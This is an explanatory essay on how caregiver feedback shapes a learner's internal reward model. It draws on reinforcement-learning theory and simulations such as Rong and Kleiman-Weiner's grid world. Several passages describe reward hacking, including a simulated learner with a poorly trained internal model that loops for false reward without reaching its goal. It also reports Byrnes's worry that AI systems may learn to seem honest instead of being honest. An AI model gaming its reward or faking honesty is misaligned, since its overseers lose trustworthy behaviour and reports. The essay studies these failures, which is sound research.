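# How Caregiver Feedback Shapes the Accuracy of an Agent's Internal Reward Model

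## What an internal reward model is and what makes it accurate

A small child usually tidies up because somebody asks her to and thanks her afterwards. Some months later, she may put her blocks away while her parents are out of the room and nobody will thank her. The parents' thanks were caregiver feedback, which is any response by a parent, tutor, teacher or rater that lets a learner know how good its behaviour was, whether or not the person meant to teach. Without that feedback, the child still judges a clear floor to be better than a littered one. She does this with an internal reward model, a learned means of producing a reward when nobody else supplies one. Some computer simulations give their learners an explicit component for this, an "internal social reward model", but in a child we have to infer it from what she does.

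### Reward, value and policy

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward and punishment without anyone showing it the right answer. At each moment the agent is in some state (for example, a child is in a room with blocks on the floor). It takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward signal, a single number for how good that step was. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The policy is separate from the reward, since a child can know that tidying is good and still not do it.

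Reward applies to a single step, while the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose picking up blocks is dull and gives the child a reward of −1 now, the next step gives 0, and the step after that brings a bedtime story with a reward of 3. If γ is 0.9, the value of starting to tidy is −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43, so a child who looks ahead will start even though the immediate reward is negative.

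Agents rarely know such totals in advance. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent compares V(s), its current estimate of the value of state s, with the reward r it receives plus its estimate for the next state, s′, discounted by γ. The difference is the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). The agent raises V(s) when the error is positive and lowers it when the error is negative. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese worth 1. The mouse expected nothing, so the error is 1, and from then on it expects something good when it hears the sound. The firing of dopamine neurons roughly follows this error, which is a large part of why neuroscientists took up the theory.

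An animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal, as Singh, Lewis and Barto pointed out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). The usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies the reward, is therefore misleading for animals. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call the resulting difficulty the reward paradox. Nobody outside scores an animal's actions, so its brain has to work out which sensations are good. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations like any others, and the same must hold for a mother's "well done". Even with her parents in the room, then, a child makes her own reward out of what she sees and hears. Her parents' reactions are a very informative part of what she sees and hears, and she loses them when her parents leave.

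### How a neutral thing becomes rewarding

A clear floor is neutral to a baby, but neutral things can become rewarding. Rigoli (2026) reviewed the experiments on how this happens in *On the origin of the reward function* and found evidence for two routes. The better-documented route is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral regularly precedes something the learner already likes and takes on some of its value. For example, if parents give a child cake for every exam passed, passing exams may become rewarding in itself.

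A child who tidies alone may have come to find tidying rewarding, or she may simply expect praise later, in which case tidying is a means and she has acquired no new reward. Parkinson and colleagues distinguished these two possibilities in rats in a 2005 experiment that Rigoli's review relies on heavily. They showed the rats a visual cue followed by sugar water, then put them off sugar water by giving it to them with a chemical that causes sickness. Finally, they offered a lever that produced only the cue. The rats still pressed it, although a rat that wanted the cue only for the sake of the sugar water would have had no reason to.

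Rigoli describes this build-up with Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 formula, V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t)), where V is the value of the cue, R is the reward that follows and α is the speed of learning. With α at 0.5 and a reward of 1, the cue's value is 0.5 after one pairing, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. If R drops to zero, the value falls back toward zero, and animals do gradually stop working for a cue that no longer leads to a reward. Tidying learned through praise may therefore fade once the praise stops. However, ordinary conditioned responses often return in a new place or after a pause, and people largely keep the ethical values they formed in childhood and adolescence. Whether acquired rewards return in the same way is an open question.

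The other route is imitative incentive learning, in which the learner sees someone pursue something and starts pursuing it too. Greer and Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct response, and the discs made no difference to their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children did to get them. After that, the discs did improve their performance. Nobody had ever exchanged a disc for anything, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want the discs for their own sake, and considers the small group of studies like this one the best evidence for imitative incentive learning.

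Experimenters have turned lights and discs into rewards, but nobody has yet shown how either route could turn a general idea such as "being tidy" or "being generous" into one, which is what a parent would most like to understand. Rigoli speculates that the brain generalises. Someone who has learned to like attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to parents may at some point infer that all three are ways of "respecting tradition", and pursue that from then on.

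### What reward stands for

De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, thinks the trouble starts with the word "reward", which has to refer to both a teaching signal simple enough for innate machinery to produce and what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

Nativists treat reward as a teaching signal that food, sex, bodily harm and the like trigger from birth. On their view, everything else has value only because it predicts those events. This view fits the equations best, since temporal-difference learning needs a stable number tied to recognisable events. But it also implies that science and love are roundabout ways of stimulating oneself, and that the best possible life is one spent pressing a button that triggers the signal, which engineers call wireheading. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard such behaviour, for instance compulsive scrolling, as a disorder and can resist it on reflection.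 Juechems and Summerfield add that a hamburger loses its appeal for someone nervous before an exam or for a committed vegetarian, and a fixed innate signal cannot easily explain the effect of a moral conviction. The rat findings are weaker evidence against nativism than they might seem, because a nativist can answer that the cue carried stored value from earlier training and was never a reward in the strict sense. Rigoli finds this too strict because it rules out learned rewards by definition. The dispute seems partly verbal, since something the rat had learned was now functioning as a reward.

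On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals, including learned ones. Juechems and Summerfield model this with setpoints, an idea they borrow from theories of hunger and thirst. In their model, a person has a setpoint θ* for each thing they care about, such as body temperature, financial stability or moral worth, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the current state θ closer to θ*. A child who has formed the goal of a tidy room therefore finds tidying it rewarding even if nobody else rewards her.

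People can create rewards this way at short notice, as Molinaro and Collins found in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their participants learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, correct answers earned points. In others, correct answers produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled "goal" moments before. Participants learned from the images, but less well than from points, even when a block used only one goal image. Their learning got worse as the number of goal images rose from one to four. In a further experiment, people learned better when a single feature, such as colour, separated the goal images from the rest. Molinaro and Collins take this to mean that people reduce a goal to a simple rule that they can apply with little effort. "A clear floor is good" would be such a rule, and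 it would be wrong whenever the floor is clear but the room is untidy, or the reverse.

The goal-based view has its own difficulty in explaining where goals come from. Acquiring a new ultimate goal seems to be a form of learning, but learning needs an aim, which ultimate goals are supposed to supply. De Font-Reaulx also doubts that calories and a mathematical proof play similar enough roles in the mind to share a name.

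According to the alternative, evidentialism, the mind tries to maximise a hidden quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. Reward signals are evidence about this quantity rather than the goal itself, much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is. Pressing the button then produces only misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and an agent that knows where the signal came from can discount it. Reasoning can also correct the agent's estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

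Let u(s, a, s′) be the basic value of a single step and o the signal the agent receives after it. On this view, if o is right on average for every step, meaning that its expected value given s, a and s′ equals u(s, a, s′), ordinary temporal-difference learning settles on the correct long-run values, at least in the simple case where the agent keeps a separate entry for each state. Individual signals can be badly wrong as long as their errors average out. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent that fails to learn because its basic value is healthy eating but its signal is sugar. More meals do not help this agent, because the sugar in each cake gives it more evidence that cake is valuable.

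De Font-Reaulx argues that this is still reinforcement learning, because the standard theory is the special case in which signal and target coincide. A harder objection is that basic value sounds like a mysterious moral substance. The answer is that it is only a role in the mind, just as one can explain the whole psychology of a man who strives for holiness without believing that holiness exists. That is fair, but if basic value is whatever the mind treats as its aim, it is still unclear what would make a child's estimate of it correct, and de Font-Reaulx leaves that as a further question. Others doubt the framework that all these views share. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a reward signal one of the dogmas of their field, and Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that representations of reward and expected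 value don't contain all of a person's values.

### Accurate about what

Before we can call an internal reward model accurate, we have to name its target value, which is what the model is supposed to track. The target might be the feedback the caregiver gave, what the caregiver meant by it, or what is actually good for the learner.

For example, a father might look in at bedtime and praise his daughter if the floor is clear, more warmly the sooner it is clear. He wants her to put her toys in their boxes so that she can find them again. One night she is coming down with a fever, though neither of them knows it. She would earn the most praise by shoving everything under the bed, which is quickest, even though her father wants her to use the boxes. It would be best for her to leave the toys where they are and go to sleep. A model that reproduced his praise exactly would be perfectly accurate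 about his feedback, but wrong about what he intends and what is good for her.

Even with the target fixed, accuracy can be measured in several ways, and the measures disagree more than one would expect. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the model's scores and the target. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons the model orders correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for language models in which a comparison counts as correct only if the preferred answer outscores every rejected one. Regret is the value a learner loses by acting on its model. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) gives the usual formula, R(π) = Q(π*) − Q(π), which is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in use.

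Here are three imaginary models of the father's intention. On the scale they use, putting things in the boxes is worth 6, putting them under the bed is worth 5 because nobody will trip over them there, and leaving them on the floor is worth 0.

| | Father's intention | Near miss | Doubled | Lower two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys in boxes | 6 | 5.4 | 12 | 6 |
| Toys under the bed | 5 | 5.6 | 10 | 0 |
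| Toys left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | – | 0.24 | 20.3 | 16.7 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Action chosen | boxes | under the bed | boxes | boxes |
| Regret | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The near miss has by far the smallest error, yet it is the only model that leads to the wrong action. The doubled model has a very large error but still leads to the right one. Ranking accuracy is a better measure, but it scores the near miss and the swapped model equally, even though only the near miss leads to a worse choice. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes extreme cases of the problem with squared distance. Multiplying a reward by a huge number makes the distance huge but leaves the order of all policies unchanged. When a reward close to zero is compared with its own negative, the distance is tiny even though the order is exactly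 reversed.

In the table, the near miss loses only one point, but average error becomes misleading when there are many options. Suppose the girl can choose from a hundred evening activities, and her model is exact about ninety-nine of them but scores the other, which is worthless, at 10. The mean squared error is 1, a twentieth of the doubled model's, yet she chooses the worthless activity every night and loses 6 points each time. A learner that seeks high reward will tend to find the places where its model overestimates reward. Engineers call it reward hacking when the learner raises its reward signal through behaviour that does not serve the target value.

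This is also why a good test score proves less than it seems to. Skalse and colleagues note that testing a model on a sample of situations shows that it is accurate in situations of that kind, but a learner that acts on the model moves into others. Measuring the learner's regret directly takes a lot of computation, and a bad result might come from poor planning rather than the reward. For much the same reasons, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the learned and true rewards rank a large and varied set of whole courses of behaviour, including ones that no competent agent would choose. Skalse and colleagues propose a more exact measure. They first remove differences that cannot change the order of any two policies, such as overall scale, or a bonus for approaching the toy box that the child forfeits on walking away. Then they measure the distance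 between what remains, which they prove bounds the worst possible regret from above and below. The calculation requires knowing the true reward and how the environment works, so it can be done for a simulation but not for a child.

Noise and bias in feedback affect the accuracy of the reward model differently. Noise is random error, as when the father is tired on Tuesday and effusive on Wednesday, and it averages out over many evenings. Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. If he praises any clear floor, more evenings of praise only make the girl surer that putting things under the bed is fine. De Font-Reaulx's condition for learning tolerates noise but excludes bias. How fast noise averages out is easy to calculate, but the calculation doesn't account for coverage, the range of situations and actions on which the learner got feedback. Sparse feedback, which follows only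 a small share of what the learner does, can still have good coverage if it comes on many kinds of occasion. Frequent feedback can have poor coverage, as when a child is praised every night in one bedroom but still has to guess what to do in her grandparents' kitchen.

### When the true reward is not the most useful one

A closer match to the target may not be better, although the discussion so far assumes it is. Singh, Lewis and Barto define the optimal reward for a given learner as the one that leads it to the highest fitness over its lifetime and across the environments it might face, where fitness is whatever the designer wants or evolution selects for. This definition doesn't require the optimal reward to resemble fitness.

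In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the reward functions that produced the fittest agents did not reward fitness alone. In one simulation, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step in which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 did best. Some rewards made agents avoid thirst so strongly that they did not eat often enough. In another simulation, food was available only in the second half of the agent's life, in boxes it had to open. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start. This had no benefit for the first 10,000 steps. When the food arrived, though, the agent already knew how to open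 the boxes, while agents with a reward based on fitness still had to learn.

Evolutionary economists take a similar view of appetites. Brennan, Lo and Zhao's review of that literature in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports that natural selection need not favour preferences that directly maximise expected fitness, particularly where agents have limited information. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes the relevant distinction, between a reward that defines the task and one that serves as "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it.

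Shang and colleagues found a modern counterpart in the training of language models. The usual method raises the probability of answers that score above the current average, with larger increases for answers that are already common. A mediocre answer that starts out common can therefore gain probability and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring that answer lower than it deserves avoids the delay. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, but full-sized experiments supported the practical lesson. Ranking measures that weight mistakes by the harm they do to training usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

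The objection is sound, but it applies more to some measures of accuracy than others. A penalty for thirst is an error if we compare it with fitness at each step. But if we measure regret for the learner that will actually use the reward, with its limited foresight and poor exploration, the thirst penalty is the better reward. A parent who gives more praise for brushed teeth than one evening's brushing deserves may be doing something similar.

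How long such a reward stays useful depends on the learner. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested an agent that hunted worms in three dead-end corridors, varying how far ahead it could plan from zero to nine steps. The designer cared only about worms eaten, but adding a bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently made it search the corridors systematically. At some planning depths, the best such reward helped the agent as much as planning at least two steps further would have. It did not help an agent that could not plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to find every worm without the bonus. A child's foresight also grows, so an exaggerated reward that helps at age three may have no effect at ten, or may get in the way if it has become hard to change by then.

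## A simulated learner whose caregiver leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a simple counterpart to the girl who tidies her blocks while her parents are out. They trained a program to move to a green square by rewarding it each time it got there, then took the rewards away to see whether it would keep going there. They wanted to know how a learner can carry on, and even learn new things, once the person who told it what was good is gone.

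### The grid and the caregiver

The learner moves on a five-by-five grid, where it can turn ninety degrees or step one square forward. An episode lasts 20 steps. At the start, the program places the learner, the green square and three obstacles at random, and if the learner reaches the green square, it gets a new grid for the remaining steps. Each forward step carries a penalty of 0.045 to discourage wandering, while turning has no penalty. The caregiver is represented only by a number, which is 0.4 when the learner reaches the green square and 0 at every other step. Walking from one corner to the opposite one takes eight forward steps, for a total penalty of 0.36, so with nothing in the way, reaching the green square always yields a net gain of at least 0.04.

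The caregiver stays for 6,000 episodes and then leaves for good. Throughout, the learner tries to maximise the discounted total of

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

Here R_e is the reward from the environment, which in this world is only the penalty for moving. R_s is the social reward, and R_i is the internal reward, which comes from the learner's own model of the caregiver. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the learner gets either the social reward or the internal one, never both. Stepping onto the green square gives a total reward of −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355 while the caregiver is present. Afterwards it gives −0.045 + R_i, which is 0.355 if the internal model is exactly right and −0.045 if the learner has no internal model.

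The formula assumes that the learner likes praise, since R_s goes straight into its utility. A child has to learn that "well done" is good, a step the simulation skips. The formula also assumes that the learner knows when the caregiver is absent. In Rescorla and Wagner's formula, a cue loses its value when the expected reward stops coming. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner avoids this because it treats praise it could not have received as missing data and leaves its internal model unchanged. If it recorded a zero for every step it took alone and kept training the model on those zeros, the internal reward would fade too.

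### Learning to predict the caregiver

The internal social reward model is a neural network with the same design as the policy network. It takes the current state and the chosen action as input and predicts the reward the caregiver would give. The learner stores every social reward it receives during the first phase, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between these rewards (R_s) and its predictions (R_i).

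Nearly all the stored rewards are zeros, so a network can have a low error without learning anything useful. If one step in twenty earns 0.4, a network that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore balanced the training batches by the size of the reward. If half of a batch consists of visits to the green square, the same network has an error of 0.08, which it can reduce only by learning to distinguish those visits from other steps.

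Balancing the batch probably makes a half-trained network overestimate rewards, a side effect that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner do not discuss. When a network can't yet distinguish a goal visit from an ordinary step, the prediction that minimises its squared error is the average reward in the batch. That average is 0.2 in the balanced batch, but would be 0.02 in the original data.

Predicting the reward is much easier than earning it. The network only has to detect that the green square is straight ahead and that the learner is stepping forward, whereas the policy has to plan a route round the obstacles several moves ahead. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's idea depends on this difference. If the reward model works in new surroundings before the policy does, the learner can use it to practise there without a caregiver.

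### After the caregiver leaves

Learners without an internal model soon stopped visiting the green square. Each forward step still carried a penalty of 0.045, and no reward offset it any more, so the best thing to do was to stay put and turn in circles. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this unlearning, though it was a sensible response to the new situation. Learners with an internal model kept reaching the green square as often as learners whose caregiver had stayed, with no measurable loss over ten runs.

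This persistence is weaker evidence for an internal reward than it may seem, because a learner that stopped learning when the caregiver left would also have kept walking to the green square out of habit. The next experiment is more informative because it includes such a learner.

The caregiver rewarded learners for 6,000 episodes on grids with a single obstacle. The learners then moved to grids with five obstacles. The "frozen" learners kept their existing policy and stopped learning. The "oracle" learners trained for another 6,000 episodes with the caregiver's true rewards, to show the best performance one could expect. A third group trained for just as long using only their internal reward model. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then scored every learner on 100 new episodes by the reward the caregiver would have given.

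The frozen learners had some success. Learners with an internal model did significantly better (p < 0.05), and their scores did not differ significantly from the oracle's (p = 0.32). The pattern was the same on a few grids that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner designed by hand, except for one divided into four rooms, where all three groups did about as well as possible. Ten runs are too few to show that the internal model was as good as the caregiver, but they do show that a learner can learn something from a learned reward that it cannot get from habit alone.

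However, the move only made the route harder to find. The extra obstacles didn't change what earned the reward, so a reward model that was accurate with one obstacle needed no changes for five. In the girl's case, this would be like moving to a more cluttered bedroom where a clear floor was still good. The experiment didn't test how an internal model would perform if what earned the reward changed, as it would if she went to stay with grandparents who like toys left out where the baby can reach them.

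### Helping another agent

Many of the values parents try to pass on concern other people, so Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a second world in which the caregiver rewards the learner when a different agent reaches the green square. This other agent heads for the square whenever it has a path and otherwise stands still. Seven fixed obstacles leave corridors that branch but never loop, and a boulder at the busiest junction always blocks the other agent's way to the square. The other agent can get through only if the learner picks up the boulder and moves it.

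The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. Learners without an internal model stopped helping, while those with one kept clearing the way for the other agent in new grids. The task was hard, and even with the caregiver present, the other agent reached its goal in well under half of episodes.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" that people feel when they help. But the learner has come to value an arrangement of pieces on a board, and its internal model contains nothing about how the other agent fares. People may learn something more general. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* proposes that we can come to associate reward with another person's happiness itself, whatever its outward signs. It reports four online experiments on this idea with 1,500 American adults. The participants were playing for money, though, so the results apply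 only indirectly to a child who earns praise for helping.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that their caregiver rewards the learner at an odd moment. A real parent would probably praise the learner for moving the boulder, since its part is then done. But this learner would conclude that moving boulders is good in itself, and would presumably keep moving them even when nobody needed to get past. Its internal model would match the caregiver's feedback but not the caregiver's intention. To learn the intention, it would have to treat the praise as a message and work out why the caregiver was pleased.

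### How accuracy grows with feedback

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner varied the number of social rewards in the training data up to 120,000, or one for every step of 6,000 episodes. They report that each time this number doubled, the internal model's mean squared error on situations absent from its training data fell about tenfold.

This is a power law, not an exponential function as they describe it. If L(n) is the error after n rewards, the finding is that L(2n) = L(n)/10 for any n. A power law L(n) = A·n^(−k) has this property because doubling n always multiplies the error by 2^(−k). Setting 2^(−k) equal to 1/10 gives k = log₂10, or about 3.3. In an exponential function, L(n) = A·e^(−cn), the error falls tenfold each time the learner receives a fixed number of additional rewards. The effect of doubling n would then depend on n, since going from 60,000 to 120,000 adds twice as many rewards as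 going from 30,000 to 60,000.

The table compares two such curves, both of which start at an error of 0.001 after 30,000 rewards and fall tenfold by 60,000.

| Rewards observed | Error under a power law | Error under an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 60,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 90,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 120,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 240,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Under the power law, each further tenfold improvement takes twice as much feedback as the one before, whereas under the exponential each takes the same 30,000 rewards. A caregiver deciding whether to continue would want to know which law applies.

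Neither curve can hold over the whole range. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's plotted errors fall from roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, which under the tenfold rule takes only two doublings of the number of rewards. If the error is 10⁻⁵ after 120,000 rewards, the power law puts it at about 0.04 after 10,000, which is what a network would score by always answering 0.2. After 5,000 rewards it would be about 0.38, but a network that guesses between 0 and 0.4 cannot have an error above 0.16. The tenfold rule is therefore best read as a rough description of the later part of the curve.

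The improvement is still very fast because this caregiver makes no mistakes, so a single example is enough to show what a given step is worth. When a learner has to average out random mistakes in its feedback, doubling the feedback typically only halves the squared error. The count of 120,000 also includes the steps on which the caregiver gave 0. These zeros are informative because the caregiver watches every step, so a 0 always means that the learner has not reached the goal. A parent's silence is less informative, since the parent may just be distracted.

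The network was not simply memorising. The learner, the green square and three obstacles can be arranged on the grid in about 4.25 million ways, counting the direction the learner faces, and 120,000 steps would cover less than 3% of them even if none repeated. But the test situations were of the same kind as the training situations, so the low error shows accuracy only on familiar kinds of grid.

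### An internal model with too little training

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained an internal model on one twelfth of the usual data, or about 10,000 rewards. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose, within a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, while the number of goals it reached fell, within a range of roughly 1 to 0.75. The learner had found places where it could loop for internal reward without ever reaching the green square. This is reward hacking, though the learner is exploiting its own mistaken idea of what the caregiver wanted.

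Very small errors are enough to cause this. Suppose the internal model gives a false reward of 0.02 for an ordinary step. Over an episode of 20 steps that adds up to 0.4, the same as the reward for one visit to the green square, ignoring movement penalties and discounting. Each forward step carries a penalty of 0.045, but turning on the spot carries none. Reaching a goal four squares away is therefore worth only 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, and a learner that turned on the spot for the whole episode would match that with a false reward of 0.011 per step. A loop that involves walking needs larger errors to offset the penalty for each forward step.

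A false reward of 0.02 on every ordinary step would give a mean squared error of about 0.0004. That is within the range of errors that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner plotted, and it looks negligible beside the 0.16 that a network scores by missing a goal visit completely. But a learner that repeats the mistake 20 times in an episode collects 0.4 in false reward, as much as it would get from a goal. A tiny average error can also hide a larger one that the learner could exploit, as with the girl's hundred evening activities. An error of 10⁻⁵ could consist of a false reward of about 0.03 in one situation out of a hundred, and 20 steps there would yield more reward than a goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner saw no such behaviour in their fully trained models.

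Half-trained networks' tendency to overestimate rewards may be part of the explanation, since training on balanced batches pushes uncertain guesses upward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not test this. They could test it by training the small model on unbalanced batches, or by correcting its guesses for how rare rewards are.

The learner got worse with practice after the caregiver left. It could already find the green square by then, and would have done better to stop learning. Over the plotted period, it still reached most of the goals it had reached before, whereas learners with no internal model stopped completely. A poor internal model was therefore better than none in this world, at least for a while.

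Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report behaviour at only two amounts of feedback, about 10,000 and 120,000 rewards, and this is the main gap in the evidence on how much feedback is enough. They show that prediction error falls steadily as feedback increases, but not how many goals the learner reaches at the amounts in between. The loops might disappear gradually, or all at once at a threshold that nobody has located.

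### When to stop giving feedback

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use the learning curve to suggest when a young animal or a child is ready for independence. Let n be the amount of feedback so far, B(n) the benefit to the learner of an internal model trained on that much, and C(n) the cost. The cost includes the caregiver's effort and the delay before the learner starts to lead a productive life of its own. The learner is ready when

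∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

that is, when one more piece of feedback would bring less benefit than it costs.

The power law makes this rule more specific. Suppose the learner's benefit falls in proportion to its squared error, and by a fixed amount for each piece of feedback. This error falls as n^(−3.3), so the improvement from one more reward falls as n^(−4.3), or about twentyfold each time n doubles. The best stopping point therefore depends only weakly on the value of an accurate internal model. If that value became ten times as large, the learner should stay only about 70% longer. The dependence is weak because the learning curve is steep, and a slower curve would make the length of childhood depend more on the value of accuracy.

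The rule works only if each additional piece of feedback is worth less than the one before. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's failure case gives some reason to doubt this. If a learner with very little feedback will go in circles anyway, one more reward does it almost no good, and under the rule it would count as ready to leave. But a long stretch of further feedback might still be well worthwhile if it removed the loops. One would then have to weigh the total benefits and drawbacks of staying until that point, because looking only at the next step would be misleading.

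The rule also assumes that the caregiver's values are good for the learner. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner justify this by supposing that the caregiver passes on values that a culture has refined over generations. They accept that a learner can't know how useful a more accurate internal model will be, and suggest that cultural evolution could estimate the average benefit instead. But a custom that suits the average child may end care too early for a child who is about to move somewhere very different. The rule also adds the caregiver's costs to the learner's, although a tired parent and a dependent child may well disagree about when to stop.

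Flexible learning may also require a long childhood. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a more structured learner, with built-in expectations about what is likely to be valuable, would need fewer examples than a neural network. But it would struggle to learn values that did not fit those expectations, such as an elaborate ritual with no obvious purpose. Evolution could not have built in expectations for every ritual people would later invent, so it might have favoured a slower learner that can acquire almost any of them.

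### How far the model applies to children

The caregiver in these simulations is always attentive and never wrong. It rewards exactly the outcome it wants, and nothing suggests that reaching the green square could be bad for the learner. The feedback therefore matches both what the caregiver wants and what is good for the learner, so a model that predicts the feedback also predicts the other two. If the caregiver's praise were noisy or biased, the same training would reproduce some of those errors. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not fit their model to human data. They show that an internal reward model could keep a learned behaviour going, but not whether children have one.

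The sudden departure is another simplification. In a second version of the paper, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner mention that people who teach with rewards give fewer of them once the learner is doing well. Their formula allows the caregiver to be present less and less often, but a caregiver who stays and praises less would have a different effect, because the learner would store each unpraised success as a zero. If it received 0.4 for its first fifty visits to the green square and nothing for the next fifty, a model trained on squared error would settle on about 0.2. The learner would then value its goal half as much because it had mastered it. It has no way to work out that the praise stopped because success is now expected, as a child presumably can when her father stops remarking on the tidy floor.

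Animal experiments offer some support for the idea that a learned reward can outlast its source. Rigoli describes work by Rescorla in which animals learned that a light preceded food and then, without any food, that a tone preceded the light. After the food lost its appeal, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. The tone's value had apparently become independent of the food. However, nobody has yet checked whether animals would work to hear such a tone, which is what an internal reward requires.

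### Imagined approval

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has a different explanation of why people keep to their values when alone. He proposes that people have an innate drive, which he calls approval reward. It makes them feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and bad when that person thinks poorly of them. Imagining the person's reaction produces a weaker version of the same feeling. Byrnes thinks people imagine such reactions perhaps thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the result is what we call pride.

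On this account, the girl who tidies alone is rewarded by a fleeting thought of how pleased her father would be, even if she knows he will never find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and still being afraid, despite knowing that the spider cannot get out.

Both accounts predict that she will tidy while her parents are out, but they differ on what would make her stop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal model attaches reward to the tidy room itself and no longer depends on the caregiver. In Byrnes's account, the reward depends on whose approval she imagines and what she thinks of that person. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. If the girl stopped admiring her father, or learned that he had never cared about the floor, imagined approval should quickly stop motivating her, while an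 internal model of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's kind would keep rewarding a tidy room. An experimenter could test this much as Parkinson and colleagues tested their rats, by lowering the child's opinion of the person who praised her and then seeing whether she still does what that person praised.

Imagined approval could also cover situations that stored feedback doesn't. A child can ask herself what her grandmother, or a cartoon hero, would think of something that nobody has ever praised or criticised. But the accuracy of her answer depends on how well she understands that person, and she can want approval without wanting what the approval was for. Byrnes worries that AI systems will find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, because every instance of approval involves making a good impression and only some involve telling the truth. He is also unsure whether imagined approval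 can stay accurate indefinitely without occasional real reactions to correct it.

Byrnes's evidence consists mostly of everyday observation and introspection, and the groups of brain cells that he thinks produce the drive are hypothetical. Still, his account is compatible with the simulation, which assumes that praise is rewarding. Something like the drive he proposes could explain why it is.

### Learning by watching an expert

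A caregiver can also show a learner what is good without giving it any feedback. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners that watched an expert look for rewards. The world was a ten-by-ten grid with walls and four special squares, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points with some random variation. Most other moves lost the learner a point. An episode ended when the learner found a positive reward or after 40 moves. The expert, which had practised for 120 episodes, accompanied the learner for 10 episodes and was absent for the next 10.

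The learners did not try to work out what the expert wanted. Some used decision biasing, mixing their own choices with moves that brought them closer to the expert. Others used value shaping, raising their estimate of an action's value in a given square whenever they saw the expert take that action there. Keßler and colleagues combined each method with two ways of learning from experience. Model-free learners updated their estimates only from what happened to them, while model-based learners also kept a map of which moves led where and used it to rehearse.

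While the expert was present, all the learners that watched it did better than those that learned alone, and the value shapers did as well as the expert itself. After the expert left, the value shapers maintained their performance, with or without a map. The performance of model-free learners that had followed the expert's movements collapsed, falling below that of model-free learners that had never had an expert. These followers had stayed close to the expert's path, so they had poor estimates of the value of everything else. Followers with a map recovered by rehearsing and eventually overtook the value shapers.

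The collapse may be partly due to how Keßler and colleagues tuned the learners. They chose the social learners' settings, including how strongly to follow the expert, to maximise reward during the 10 episodes when the expert was present. They tuned the solitary learners over all 20 episodes. A social learner tuned over all 20 would presumably have relied on the expert less.

A second experiment swapped the values of two of the special squares when the expert left. This put the value shapers at a disadvantage at first, because some of their raised estimates were now misleading. But by the end, all the social learners except the model-free followers had more accurate estimates than the solitary learners. Accuracy here means how well a learner's ranking of actions matched the best possible ranking for the new arrangement. It was measured only on squares the learner had visited, so the result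 does not show how accurate the estimates were elsewhere.

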